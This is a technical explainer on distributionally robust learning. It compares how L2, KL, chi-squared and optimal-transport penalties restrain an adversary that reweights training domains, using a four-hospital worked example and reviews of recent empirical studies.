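# Optimal-Transport and L2 Penalties in Distributionally Robust Learning: What Each Constrains

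## The adversary that changes the training distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for choosing a model, or making any other decision, when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss under one distribution, usually that of the training data, whereas DRO minimises the largest expected loss over a set of allowed distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

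In machine learning, the uncertainty is often about the mix of data sources. A model might train on data from several hospitals or several languages. Each source is a *domain* (some papers write group, client or environment), and the mix of domains may differ between training and use. DRO represents this uncertainty as an imaginary adversary who changes the training distribution to raise the model's loss. One way to restrain the adversary is an L2 penalty, which adds up the squared changes in weight. Another is an optimal-transport (OT) penalty, which also depends on how far the weight moves. The two penalties are easy to compare badly because the literature often pairs them with adversaries that change different things.

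### A good average and a bad domain

Empirical risk minimisation, the standard training method, minimises the average loss over the training examples. Each domain therefore counts in proportion to its number of examples, and a model can have a high loss on a small domain without raising the average much. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

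More data would help there, but it would not solve the whole problem. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) gives a simple example in which the learner knows both domains perfectly. Every input is identical, so the model only chooses what probability to give label 1. The label is always 1 in the first domain and is 1 half the time in the second. The domains are equally large, so label 1 occurs three quarters of the time overall, and the model with the lowest average loss gives it probability 3/4. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. It averages 0.29 in the first domain, 0.84 in the second, and 0.56 overall.

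A model that gives label 1 probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 in both domains. Its worst-domain loss is lower by log(2/√3), about 0.14, but its average loss is higher by about 0.13. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. Mohri and colleagues doubt that training proportions are a good guide to where that will be. They consider training across many phones, where a phone may contribute only while it is charging or online. The phones that contribute most may also belong to unusual users. They imagine a model that learns mainly from expensive phones popular with software engineers and then serves a population in which such people are 5%.

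### Training as a game

Suppose there are K domains, and write Lₖ(θ) for the average loss in domain k of a model with parameters θ. The adversary picks *domain weights* p = (p₁, …, p_K), non-negative numbers that sum to one. The model and the adversary then play

min over θ, max over p: Σₖ pₖ Lₖ(θ).

This is *Group DRO*. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains*, start from a simpler problem, finding the smallest number ε such that no domain has a loss above ε, and show that the two are equivalent. At each step, their basic algorithm draws a small batch from every domain and moves θ downhill on the weighted loss. The adversary then multiplies each pₖ by the exponential of a small constant times that domain's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The examples within each domain do not change. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally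 Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, describe the adversary's options as the set of all mixtures of the domains' distributions.

With the model fixed, the weighted loss is linear in the domain weights p. Moving weight from a domain with loss 1 to one with loss 4 raises the weighted loss by three times the amount moved, however much has already been moved. The adversary's *best response* is therefore to put all the weight on the domain with the highest loss, or to split it in any way among domains that tie for the highest. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes, in linear programming terms, that the optimum is at a corner of the set of possible weights.

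That adversary is appropriate if deployment might consist entirely of any one domain. Usually it is too pessimistic, and it also makes training fragile. Qian and colleagues point out that one domain with much higher loss than the rest will dominate learning. For example, in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate three expert models, for mathematics, code and instruction following, with the gap between student and teacher as the loss. With raw gaps, plain DRO eventually trained only on code, although instruction following had fallen furthest below its own best level.

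Rescaling each loss by its starting level did not fix the problem. A burst in the code loss raised code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high until the end of training, even though code had stopped being the worst domain. A different domain became the worst 52 times in 145 steps. Outside the bursts, the gap between the worst and second-worst domains was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in 54% of steps, so an adversary that reacts to every such difference is mostly reacting to noise.

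### A budget or a price

To restrain the adversary one needs a reference point and a distance from it. The reference point is a vector of *prior weights* q. The distance, D(p, q), can then enter in two ways. A hard limit lets the adversary choose any p with D(p, q) ≤ τ, where τ is a radius; the permitted choices form an *uncertainty set*. A penalty leaves every p available and subtracts a cost, so that the adversary maximises

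Σₖ pₖ Lₖ(θ) − λ D(p, q).

The adversary can be restricted by a hard limit on how far its group weights move from the prior weights q, or by a penalty on that distance, scaled by the *penalty strength* λ. When λ is zero, the adversary can choose any weights and the problem reduces to Group DRO. When λ is very large, the weights stay at q. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) uses such a penalty, with equal prior weights, to stop the weights collapsing onto one hard group of scans, so a large λ there brings back equal weighting.

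As Qian and colleagues note, duality pairs each radius with a value of λ, but the pairing depends on the losses, so it changes as the model learns. The choice between a radius and a penalty is often practical. Konti and colleagues start with a radius around each group's data distribution, but switch to a penalty because finding the worst case within that radius is intractable for neural networks.

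The prior weights q determine the objective that training approaches as the penalty grows. This is the ordinary average loss if q holds the domains' shares of the training sample, whereas a uniform q makes a domain with a hundred examples count as much as one with a million. Qian and colleagues also suggest setting q from outside information, such as the popularity or budget of each application that will use the model.

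It also matters that the reference q is fixed. Chen and colleagues show that the multiplicative update in Group DRO already solves a penalised problem, where the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the *previous step's weights*. This penalty slows each step but doesn't limit how far the weights can move in total, which is how one burst in the code loss could affect them for the rest of training.

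The L2 penalty on domain weights is (λ/2) Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)², and the OT penalty is λ times the OT distance. Qian and colleagues put λ/2 in front of both, so a λ value from their OT experiments must be halved to match this form.

### What optimal transport measures

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is usually pictured as the minimum cost of turning one pile of dirt into the other, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes it this way. The definition has three ingredients, and none depends on what the points are.

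Let the first distribution put probability aᵢ on point i, and let the second put bⱼ on point j. A *coupling* is a table of non-negative numbers Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from i to j. Row i must sum to aᵢ and column j to bⱼ, so that nothing appears or vanishes on the way. The *ground cost* Cᵢⱼ is the price of moving one unit from i to j, and staying in place is free. The *OT distance* is the least total cost over all couplings:

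OT(a, b) = min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ.

For continuous distributions, the table becomes a joint distribution and the sum becomes an integral. If the ground cost is a metric raised to some power, the matching root of the least cost is called the *Wasserstein distance*. Usage varies, and Namkoong, Deng and Kumar (2025) give that name to the least cost itself, without the root, in *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on DRO.

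In an example with two points 3 units apart, the ground cost is the distance and the weights change from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6). Peyré (2025) shows in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that one number determines the whole coupling in the two-point case. If s is the amount that stays at the first point, then 0.7 − s moves to the second, 0.4 − s moves back, and s − 0.1 stays at the second. None of these can be negative, so s lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The total cost is 3 × (1.1 − 2s). At s = 0.1 it is 2.7, because the plan sends 0.6 out and 0.3 back when moving 0.3 out would be enough. At s = 0.4 nothing moves back, 0.3 travels 3 units, and the cost reaches its minimum of 0.9, which is the OT distance.

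The squared L2 distance between the same weights is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the points are moved to 30 units apart, the OT distance rises to 9 while the squared L2 distance stays at 0.18. If the distance between any two different points is instead set to 1, the OT distance is 0.3. This special case is the *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.

### Which distance, and on what

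The definition allows the points to be domains, individual images or patient records. The distance and the object can therefore be chosen separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Adversary changes domain weights | Adversary changes the distribution of data points |
|---|---|---|
| **L2** | The cost is the squared change in each domain's weight. Which domain the weight came from makes no difference. | The cost is the squared change in each training example's weight. The examples themselves stay the same. |
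| **OT** | The cost is the weight moved times the ground cost between domains. | The cost is the probability moved times the ground cost between data points. Examples can turn into new ones. |

Qian and colleagues tried both distances on domain weights, so their comparison stays within one column. Most work called "Wasserstein DRO" belongs in the bottom right cell. The method of Namkoong and colleagues belongs in the top right, because it reweights individual examples under a limit on the chi-squared divergence. When the n examples start with equal weights, this divergence is n times the squared L2 distance between the old and new weights. Comparing an L2 penalty on domain weights with a Wasserstein ball on data points changes both the distance and the object it constrains, so the comparison can't show which change caused a difference in results.

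The object the adversary changes limits which distributions it can produce. Reweighting domains can only produce mixtures of the existing domains, whatever the penalty. Moving data points can produce an image that was never in the training set, such as an existing one with slightly altered pixels. Both kinds of change can also occur together. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier methods by whether they allow for errors in each client's data, in the mixture of clients, or in both. Mohri and colleagues' method covers only the mixture.

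The terminology can be confusing because an OT distance often uses the Euclidean, or L2, distance between data points as its ground cost. It is still an OT distance.

### Weight decay is something else

An L2 penalty on domain weights restrains the adversary. It differs from *weight decay*, which is what most people who train neural networks mean by "L2 penalty". Weight decay adds a multiple of the squared size of the model's parameters, λ‖θ‖², to the training loss, so it restrains the model, which is the minimising player. The two are easy to confuse because both names include "weight" and both penalties often use the letter λ.

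Weight decay can determine whether the adversary has any effect. A large network may fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every domain, so reweighting the domains barely changes the training loss. Sagawa and colleagues found this when training networks to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Group DRO and average-loss training both reached 41.1% test accuracy in the worst group. The researchers then made the weight decay a thousand times stronger, so that the network could no longer fit every example. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with average-loss training. A penalty on domain weights could not have replaced that change, because when every loss is zero the penalised adversary stays at q.

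There is also a mathematical reason for the confusion. In linear regression with squared error, suppose the adversary can move data points within an OT radius ρ, with squared Euclidean distance as the ground cost. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is then the square of the sum of the ordinary root-mean-squared error and √ρ times the Euclidean norm of the vector (θ, −1). Protecting against changes to the data is therefore equivalent to penalising the parameters, in a way closely related to weight decay. Kuhn and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, report that many popular regularisers can be interpreted as protection against an adversary in this way. The equivalence applies to the bottom-right cell of the table and does not justify treating an L2 penalty on domain weights as weight decay.

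### Four domains on a line

One toy example can illustrate both distances. Each of four hospitals, A to D, has a number that describes how its scanner is set up. Hospitals with similar settings have nearby numbers.

| Domain | Prior weight | Current loss | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.25 | 4 | 10 |

The ground cost between two hospitals is the distance between their positions, which is 1 from A to B and 8 from C to D. The average loss is 2 at the prior weights. An unrestricted adversary raises it to 4 by putting all the weight on D.

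D is both the hardest domain and the most remote. It could be the hospital that most needs a better model or a batch of mislabelled scans, and we can't tell which from the losses alone. B offers the adversary a smaller gain, with a loss only 1 above its neighbours' and a distance of 1 from each. The losses are taken from one moment in training, so solving the example means finding the adversary's best response to a fixed model. In a real run, the model would then update, changing the losses before the adversary's next turn.

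## L2 penalties on domain weights

Under an L2 penalty, the adversary's cost grows with the square of each change in weight. Each further step therefore costs more than the last while gaining no more, and the adversary usually stops partway. With the model fixed, it maximises

Σₖ pₖ Lₖ − (λ/2) Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

over non-negative weights that sum to one.

### The best response

Suppose for the moment that weights may be negative. Raising pₖ slightly adds Lₖ per unit to the weighted loss and λ(pₖ − qₖ) per unit to the penalty. At the optimum, the difference between these two must be the same number c for every domain, because otherwise the adversary could gain by shifting weight from a domain with a smaller difference to one with a larger. Hence

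pₖ = qₖ + (Lₖ − c)/λ.

Both p and q sum to one, so the corrections (Lₖ − c)/λ must sum to zero. Therefore c is the unweighted average of the K losses, L̄, even when the prior weights are unequal.

In the four-hospital example, the losses are 1, 2, 1 and 4, so L̄ is 2 and the deviations are −1, 0, −1 and 2. At λ = 8, the adversary adds an eighth of each deviation to the uniform weight of 0.25 and gets (0.125, 0.25, 0.125, 0.5). At λ = 4, it adds a quarter and gets (0, 0.25, 0, 0.75). B's weight stays the same in both cases because its loss equals the average, and the weight taken from A and C goes to D.

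Below λ = 4 the formula breaks down. At λ = 3 it gives (−0.083, 0.25, −0.083, 0.917), and a domain can't have negative weight. The remedy is to *project* this vector, which means replacing it with the closest vector, in Euclidean distance, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. Completing the square shows why this is right and not just a convenient repair. The adversary's objective equals a constant minus λ/2 times the squared distance between p and the vector with entries qₖ + Lₖ/λ, so maximising the objective means getting as close to that vector as the rules allow. (Subtracting L̄/λ from every entry doesn't change which allowed vector is closest.)

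To project, one subtracts the same constant from every entry and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the constant so that the entries sum to one. At λ = 3 the constant is 0.083 and the weights become (0, 0.167, 0, 0.833). B now loses weight too, because A and C are already at zero. At λ = 2 the adversary puts all the weight on D. An L2 penalty therefore doesn't rule out collapse onto a single domain. With equal prior weights, the collapse happens once λ is no larger than the gap between the worst and second-worst losses.

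This calculation doesn't use the hospitals' positions. If the losses stay the same, moving D from position 10 to position 3 or swapping the scanners of B and D doesn't change the weights. D gains weight because its loss is the highest. If B had the loss of 4 instead of D, B would gain weight in the same way.

Qian and colleagues do not compute the best response at every training step. Their adversary takes a small gradient step from its current weights pₜ and then projects:

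pₜ₊₁ = projection of pₜ + η(L̂ − λ(pₜ − q)),

where L̂ holds the domain losses on the current mini-batches and η is the step size. The term −λ(pₜ − q) pulls the weights back towards the prior. For the sake of the convergence rate they set η to 1/(λt) at step t. While no weight hits zero, the weights after t steps are then the best response to each domain's average loss over all the steps so far. Averaging removes much of the mini-batch noise. It also means that losses from the start of training, when the model was poor everywhere, count as much as recent ones, so the weights are slow to register that a domain has stopped being hard.

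### A charge for uneven losses

Putting the best response back into the objective gives the penalised worst case that the learner has to minimise. Moving the weights raises the weighted loss by Σₖ (Lₖ − L̄)²/λ, and the penalty takes back half of that. While no weight hits zero, the result is

Σₖ qₖ Lₖ + (1/2λ) Σₖ (Lₖ − L̄)².

The learner's objective is the prior-weighted loss plus a term that grows with the spread of the domain losses around their unweighted average. In the example, the squared deviations sum to 6, so the objective is 2 + 6/16 = 2.375 at λ = 8 and 2 + 6/8 = 2.75 at λ = 4.

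Suppose a second model has a loss of 2.2 at every hospital. Its losses have no spread, so its penalised loss is 2.2 for every λ. The first model has a lower average loss of 2, but when λ is below 15 the penalised loss adds more than 0.2 for its spread, so the learner selects the second model.

Once a weight reaches zero, the formula overstates the worst case because it allows the adversary to make that weight negative. At λ = 2, the formula gives 3.5, while the true value is 3.25.

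A hard limit on how far the weights can move adds a different term to the average loss than a penalty does. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) study an adversary who must keep the domain weights within a chi-squared radius of equal weights, which is the same as limiting their L2 distance from equal weights. They prove that the worst case is the average loss plus a multiple of the *standard deviation* of the domain losses, again provided that no weight hits its lower limit.

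The difference between variance and standard deviation matters when the scale of the losses changes during training. If every loss shrinks tenfold as the model improves, an adversary with a fixed radius keeps the same weights. With a fixed λ, the adversary gains less from moving the weights away from the prior, but the penalty for doing so is unchanged, so the weights move back towards the prior. A λ that suits the start of training may therefore leave the weights close to the prior by the end.

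### Penalising the variance directly

Adding the variance of the domain losses directly to the training objective removes the need for an adversary. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) does this with V-REx, which minimises the sum of the domain losses plus β times their variance. With equal prior weights, this objective is K times the penalised worst case above if β = K²/(2λ). For the four hospitals, λ = 8 corresponds to β = 1.

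V-REx and the L2-penalised adversary differ once the adversary would need projection to keep its weights non-negative. V-REx has no projection, so beyond that point it behaves like an adversary with negative weights. At the equivalent of λ = 3, hospital A has a weight of −0.083, so the learner can lower its objective by making worse predictions for A. An L2-penalised adversary never creates that incentive, because with non-negative weights, a higher loss in one domain can't lower the objective.

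Krueger and colleagues allow negative weights deliberately. They want a model that performs well under shifts larger than any seen between the training domains, and negative weights extrapolate beyond the mixtures that Group DRO considers. In their main example, a model sorts images of coloured handwritten digits into low and high. Green goes with the high class 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time at test. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, but its correlation with the label reverses at test.

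| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |

Group DRO fails here because colour is the better predictor in every mixture of the two training domains. An L2-penalised adversary chooses among the same mixtures, so no value of λ should stop the model from relying on colour either. V-REx succeeds by making the training losses in the two domains equal, even though this raises both.

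This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the numbers in that comparison come from tuning on the test set. Krueger and colleagues also ran V-REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a standard set of benchmarks, and this time chose models using held-out data from the training domains. V-REx scored 52.1% on a version of the colour task, against 52.0% for average-loss training. It beat average-loss training by 0.5 and 0.1 points on two of the other datasets and trailed it by 0.8 points on the third.

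They also point out that a variance penalty doesn't distinguish between a domain the model has neglected and one that is inherently noisy. If D's losses are high because its labels are unreliable, the learner can only equalize losses by predicting badly at the other hospitals. The L2 adversary has a milder form of the same problem. It makes the model devote capacity to D, but it never rewards bad predictions elsewhere.

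### Chi-squared and KL penalties

Much of the literature on penalised domain weights uses the chi-squared divergence instead of the squared L2 distance. It divides each squared change by the prior weight, giving Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²/qₖ. With equal priors this is K times the squared L2 distance, so the two penalties differ only in how λ is scaled. *SCAFF-PD* (Yu, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2023) trains a shared model across N organisations that keep their data private, and penalises the adversary with a chi-squared term of strength ρ around equal weights, which is an L2 penalty with λ = ρN.

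With unequal priors, the L2 and chi-squared penalties lead to different weights. If the hospitals have prior weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and λ is 10, the L2 best response is (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.3). A and C have the same loss and each loses 0.1, which is a quarter of A's weight and all of C's, while D's weight triples. A chi-squared adversary changes each weight in proportion to its prior, so A and C would lose the same fraction. The term it adds to the learner's objective is also a variance that weights each domain by its prior, whereas under L2 a small domain adds as much to the spread as a large one with the same deviation. When priors follow the amount of data, L2 is riskier because it can move a lot of weight onto a domain whose loss is estimated from few examples.

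Under a KL penalty, λ Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), the adversary multiplies each prior weight qₖ by exp(Lₖ/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Close to the prior, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so with equal priors, a KL penalty of strength λ acts much like an L2 penalty of strength Kλ. The table pairs the two penalties this way for the four hospitals.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D | Penalised worst case |
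|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, λ = 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 2.375 |
| KL, λ = 2 | 0.123 | 0.203 | 0.123 | 0.551 | 2.419 |
| L2, λ = 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 | 2.750 |
| KL, λ = 1 | 0.040 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.810 | 2.825 |
| L2, λ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.250 |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.977 | 3.318 |

Under KL no hospital ever drops out completely, although at the weakest setting A and C have so little weight that it hardly matters.

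KL and chi-squared put an infinite penalty on giving weight to a domain with zero prior weight, so that domain stays at zero however high its loss. The L2 penalty is finite, so the adversary can give such a domain weight. If a fifth hospital, E, is added with a loss of 4 and a prior weight of 0, and the other four keep their prior weights of 0.25, the L2 adversary gives E a weight of 0.2 at λ = 8. Whether this is desirable depends on why E had no prior weight. If E is about to start using the model, the adversary should be able to give it weight. If the model will never run there, the infinite penalty is correct. Qian and colleagues offer KL's trouble with zeros as a reason for turning to optimal transport, but L2 avoids that trouble too, so it is no reason to prefer optimal transport to L2.

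### KL penalties in recent training runs

Three studies from 2026 test penalised Group DRO on real models, but all three use a KL penalty, so they are indirect evidence about L2. Their relevance to L2 depends on how far apart the group losses are.

For speech recognition they are very close. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning*, pretrain a network on 8,122 hours of unlabelled audio in five languages. The network predicts the discrete codes that a randomly generated codebook assigns to masked stretches of sound. A single random codebook may be poor, so they use four and treat each as a group. The groups are four prediction tasks on the same audio, so reweighting them doesn't change the mix of data.

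At one training step with the penalty on, the four losses ranged from 3.41 to 3.58 and the weights from 0.234 to 0.278. Those weights match exponential reweighting at λ = 1 almost exactly. An L2 penalty with λ = 4 would have given the same weights to within 0.001, so the choice between KL and L2 hardly matters when the losses are this close. Without a penalty, one codebook received all the weight when its loss was only 0.04 above the next highest.

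After pretraining, they fine-tuned the network on labelled speech in each language and measured the share of words it got wrong:

| Weighting of the four codebooks | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.9% |
| Group DRO, no penalty | 9.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 8.6% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 8.4% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1.5 | 8.6% |

Every penalised adversary did better than equal weights, while the unrestricted adversary did worse. Portuguese, with only 161 hours of speech, improved most, from 18.9% with equal weights to 17.7% at λ = 1. This is the clearest of the three results because it fits the pattern expected if both extremes, equal weights and an unrestricted adversary, are bad.

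The medical results are harder to interpret. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* trains a small network to detect COVID-19 in chest scans from four centres, with 1,222 scans for training and 308 for validation. The reported score is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two diagnoses and then over the centres. Group DRO scored 0.817 with no penalty. With the KL penalty, it scored 0.824 at a strength of 0.1, 0.726 at 0.3, and 0.835 at 0.5. The best method without group weights, a loss that emphasises hard examples, scored 0.827. The gap between 0.827 and 0.835 corresponds to roughly three scans.

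The paper attributes the drop at 0.3 to over-regularisation, but that doesn't explain why 0.5 is the best setting. A more basic problem is that the printed equations include the penalty in the model's loss but not in the rule that updates the group weights. The penalty depends only on those weights, so it has no gradient with respect to the model. Under these equations, the penalty strength can't affect either the weights or the model's updates. Either the code differs from the equations or the sweep mostly measures variation between runs.

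In the same study's validation set, one centre has no COVID-positive scans, so the COVID score there can't rise above zero and the overall score can't exceed 0.875. The study instead attributes its near-zero COVID score at that centre to a scanner difference. *Multi-Source COVID-19 Detection via Variance Risk Extrapolation* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.96 for a V-REx model on a validation set of the same size from the same challenge, while the 2026 study lists their team at 0.776. The two figures can't have been scored the same way, so they can't be used to compare variance penalties with KL.

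A second task in the CT study has four diagnoses, with a group for each combination of gender and diagnosis. The smallest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has five training scans. Its F1 score was 0.462 with the loss that emphasises hard examples and 0.526 with unpenalised Group DRO. With the penalty, it was 0.333 at a strength of 0.1, 0.636 at 0.5, and 0.316 at 1.0. This group is probably too small to support conclusions about the penalty, although the case for treating it as its own group is stronger.

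In the third study, *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly prove results about a single artificial neuron, with either a KL or a chi-squared penalty, but they also try their update on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They continue its pretraining on up to 92 million tokens from a mixture of text domains. The baseline updates the domain weights with an exponential rule from DoReMi, an earlier application of Group DRO to language-model data. Their version adds a KL penalty and extrapolates the weights, pushing them a little further in the direction they last moved.

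Average accuracy over 11 tasks was 49.87%, against 48.91% for the baseline. About two-thirds of that gain comes from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, where accuracy rose from 56.4% to 63.6%. Across the other ten tasks the average gain is about 0.3 points, with five improving, four getting worse and one unchanged. The experiment introduced the penalty and the extrapolation together, so their effects can't be separated. Cao and colleagues present it as a preliminary illustration.

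### When the learner picks the weights

All of this assumes that a high loss marks a domain that needs attention. It may instead mark bad data, and then one would want the weights to move the other way. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, use almost the same quadratic penalty but give the choice of weights to the learner, who minimises

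Σₖ pₖ Lₖ + (λ/2) Σₖ pₖ²/mₖ,

where mₖ is the number of examples that client k holds. Up to scale and a constant, the second term is a chi-squared penalty around the clients' shares of the data. The best response therefore has the familiar form with one sign reversed, and clients with above-average losses *lose* weight.

For the four hospitals, with equal amounts of data and the penalty strength that corresponds to λ = 8, the learner picks the weights (0.375, 0.25, 0.375, 0). Hospital D gets no weight, whereas it got half when an adversary chose the weights. The spread of the losses is now subtracted from the objective instead of added, giving 2 − 0.375 = 1.625. Uneven losses therefore help the learner, because it gains more by ignoring the bad domains.

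Li and colleagues tested this on image and text data with 30% or 50% of the clients corrupted. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they divided the training images among 100 clients. When half the clients had randomly shuffled labels, standard averaging reached 47.0% accuracy and the learner-weighted method 69.7%. Both reached about 73.5% on clean data. Pixel noise did little harm to standard averaging, and the learner-weighted method brought no improvement in that case.

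The clean-data figure makes the method look better than it is. Li and colleagues set λ ten thousand times higher for clean data than for corrupted data, which in effect switches the reweighting off. In practice, λ has to be chosen without knowing whether the data is corrupted, and the experiment doesn't measure what happens to honest but unusual clients at the lower setting. The method assumes that corrupted clients have higher losses than honest ones. If D is a hospital with unfamiliar scanners, it will also have a high loss, and the learner will discard it.

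One way to rely less on training losses is to judge domains by how much they help elsewhere. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, choose a language model's domain weights to lower its loss on a separate validation set. They found that DoReMi's worst-case weights oscillate sharply, because a large language model sees most of its data only once and each domain's loss is noisy. Their method learns a probability distribution over possible mixtures, with a KL penalty that keeps it near a uniform distribution. It matched the average accuracy of RegMix, a leading method that searches for good mixtures using small training runs, with 0.8% of the training compute. Under such a rule, D's weight would depend on whether training on D improves predictions for the validation data, so the validation set would need to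 resemble the eventual use.

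## Optimal-transport penalties on domain weights

Under an optimal-transport penalty, what the adversary pays depends on where the weight goes as well as on how much of it moves. The ground costs form a K-by-K matrix M, in which Mⱼᵢ is the cost from domain j to domain i. With the model fixed, the adversary maximises

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ − λ OT(q, p)

over non-negative weights that sum to one.

### The best response

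The OT distance contains a minimisation of its own, over transport plans, which makes this look harder than the L2 problem. It turns out to be easier. The adversary pays for the plan and wants the cheapest one, so it can choose the plan and the weights together. Let Pⱼᵢ be the weight it moves from j to i. Then pᵢ is simply everything that ends up at i, and the objective becomes

Σⱼ Σᵢ Pⱼᵢ (Lᵢ − λMⱼᵢ).

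Only one constraint is left, which is that the weight starting at j must add up to qⱼ. Nothing limits how much arrives at any domain. The problem therefore splits into K separate choices, one for each starting domain. For each j, the adversary compares Lᵢ − λMⱼᵢ across all destinations, including j itself, and moves *all* of j's prior weight to the domain with the largest value. The penalised worst case is

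Σⱼ qⱼ maxᵢ (Lᵢ − λMⱼᵢ).

The optimal-transport penalty replaces each domain's own loss with the largest discounted loss across domains, where losses are discounted more the farther they are from the original domain. The prior weights determine how much weight moves from each domain but don't affect where it goes.

Cuturi and Peyré (2015), in *A Smoothed Dual Approach for Variational Wasserstein Problems*, describe this solution as a nearest-neighbour assignment with an offset, and credit it to earlier work by Carlier and colleagues. (Their formula for the optimal value leaves out the transport cost, which has to come off.)

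In the four-hospital example, the cost is the distance between scanner positions, and λ is 0.5. The table gives the discounted loss for every start and destination.

| Weight starts at | Ends at A | Ends at B | Ends at C | Ends at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | **1.5** | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0.5 | **2** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | **1.5** | 1 | 0 |
| D | −4 | −2.5 | −3 | **4** |

The adversary moves the weight of A and C to B and leaves D's weight where it is. The resulting weights are (0, 0.75, 0, 0.25), and the penalised worst case is (1.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 4)/4 = 2.25.

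D has the highest loss but gains no weight, because moving C's weight there would raise the loss by 3 per unit and incur a transport cost of 4 per unit. B, whose loss equals the average, ends up with three quarters of the weight, whereas its weight never rose under the L2 penalty. An OT adversary with this cost matrix represents the worry that future patients will come from hospitals similar to the current ones but somewhat harder.

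D can't lose weight either. No discounted loss can exceed the highest loss, so the domain with the highest loss always keeps at least its prior weight. Only A and C lose weight, and the model's next update ignores their examples.

### Thresholds and jumps

As λ falls, the weights stay fixed for a while and then jump.

| λ | Weights | Penalised worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 |
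| 2/7 to 1 | (0, 0.75, 0, 0.25) | 2.5 − 0.5λ |
| 2/9 to 2/7 | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 3 − 2.25λ |
| Below 2/9 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 4 − 6.75λ |

The weight on A and C moves to B when 2 − λ exceeds 1, which happens when λ is below 1. C's weight goes to D instead of B when 4 − 8λ exceeds 2 − λ, which happens when λ is below 2/7. When λ is below 2/9, the weight still at B also goes to D.

The adversary keeps the prior weights as long as no two domains differ in loss by more than λ times the distance between them. In the example, this holds for any λ above 1, because the steepest rise in loss is 1 unit over 1 unit of distance, from A or C to B. The loss rises by 3 from C to D, but over a distance of 8. An L2 adversary changes the weights in response to any difference in loss, so the OT penalty has an advantage when the differences are mostly sampling noise.

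The advantage disappears near a threshold. Suppose λ stays at 0.5 and training lowers B's loss from 1.51 to 1.49 while the other losses stay the same. B's weight drops from 0.75 to 0.25, because the weight that had moved from A and C goes back to them. If B's loss then rises a little while the model trains on other domains, that weight moves to B again. With an L2 penalty at λ = 8, the same 0.02 change in loss would change B's weight by about 0.002.

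The form of the ground cost also matters. If it is a distance, it satisfies the triangle inequality, and there is nothing to gain by moving a domain's own weight elsewhere when that domain receives weight. If B receives weight from A, and B's own weight would do better at D, then A's weight would also do better at D than at B, because the transport cost from A to D is no higher than the cost from A to B plus the cost from B to D.

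Squared distances can violate the triangle inequality. With squared distances as the cost and λ = 0.022, the adversary moves A's weight to B and B's original weight to D. A real change in the mix of hospitals seems unlikely to look like this, so plain distances seem the better default for domain weights.

### When every move costs one

Now suppose that moving weight between any two different domains costs 1. The OT distance becomes the total variation, and the only destination worth considering is the domain with the highest loss, Lmax. The penalised worst case simplifies to

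Σⱼ qⱼ max(Lⱼ, Lmax − λ).

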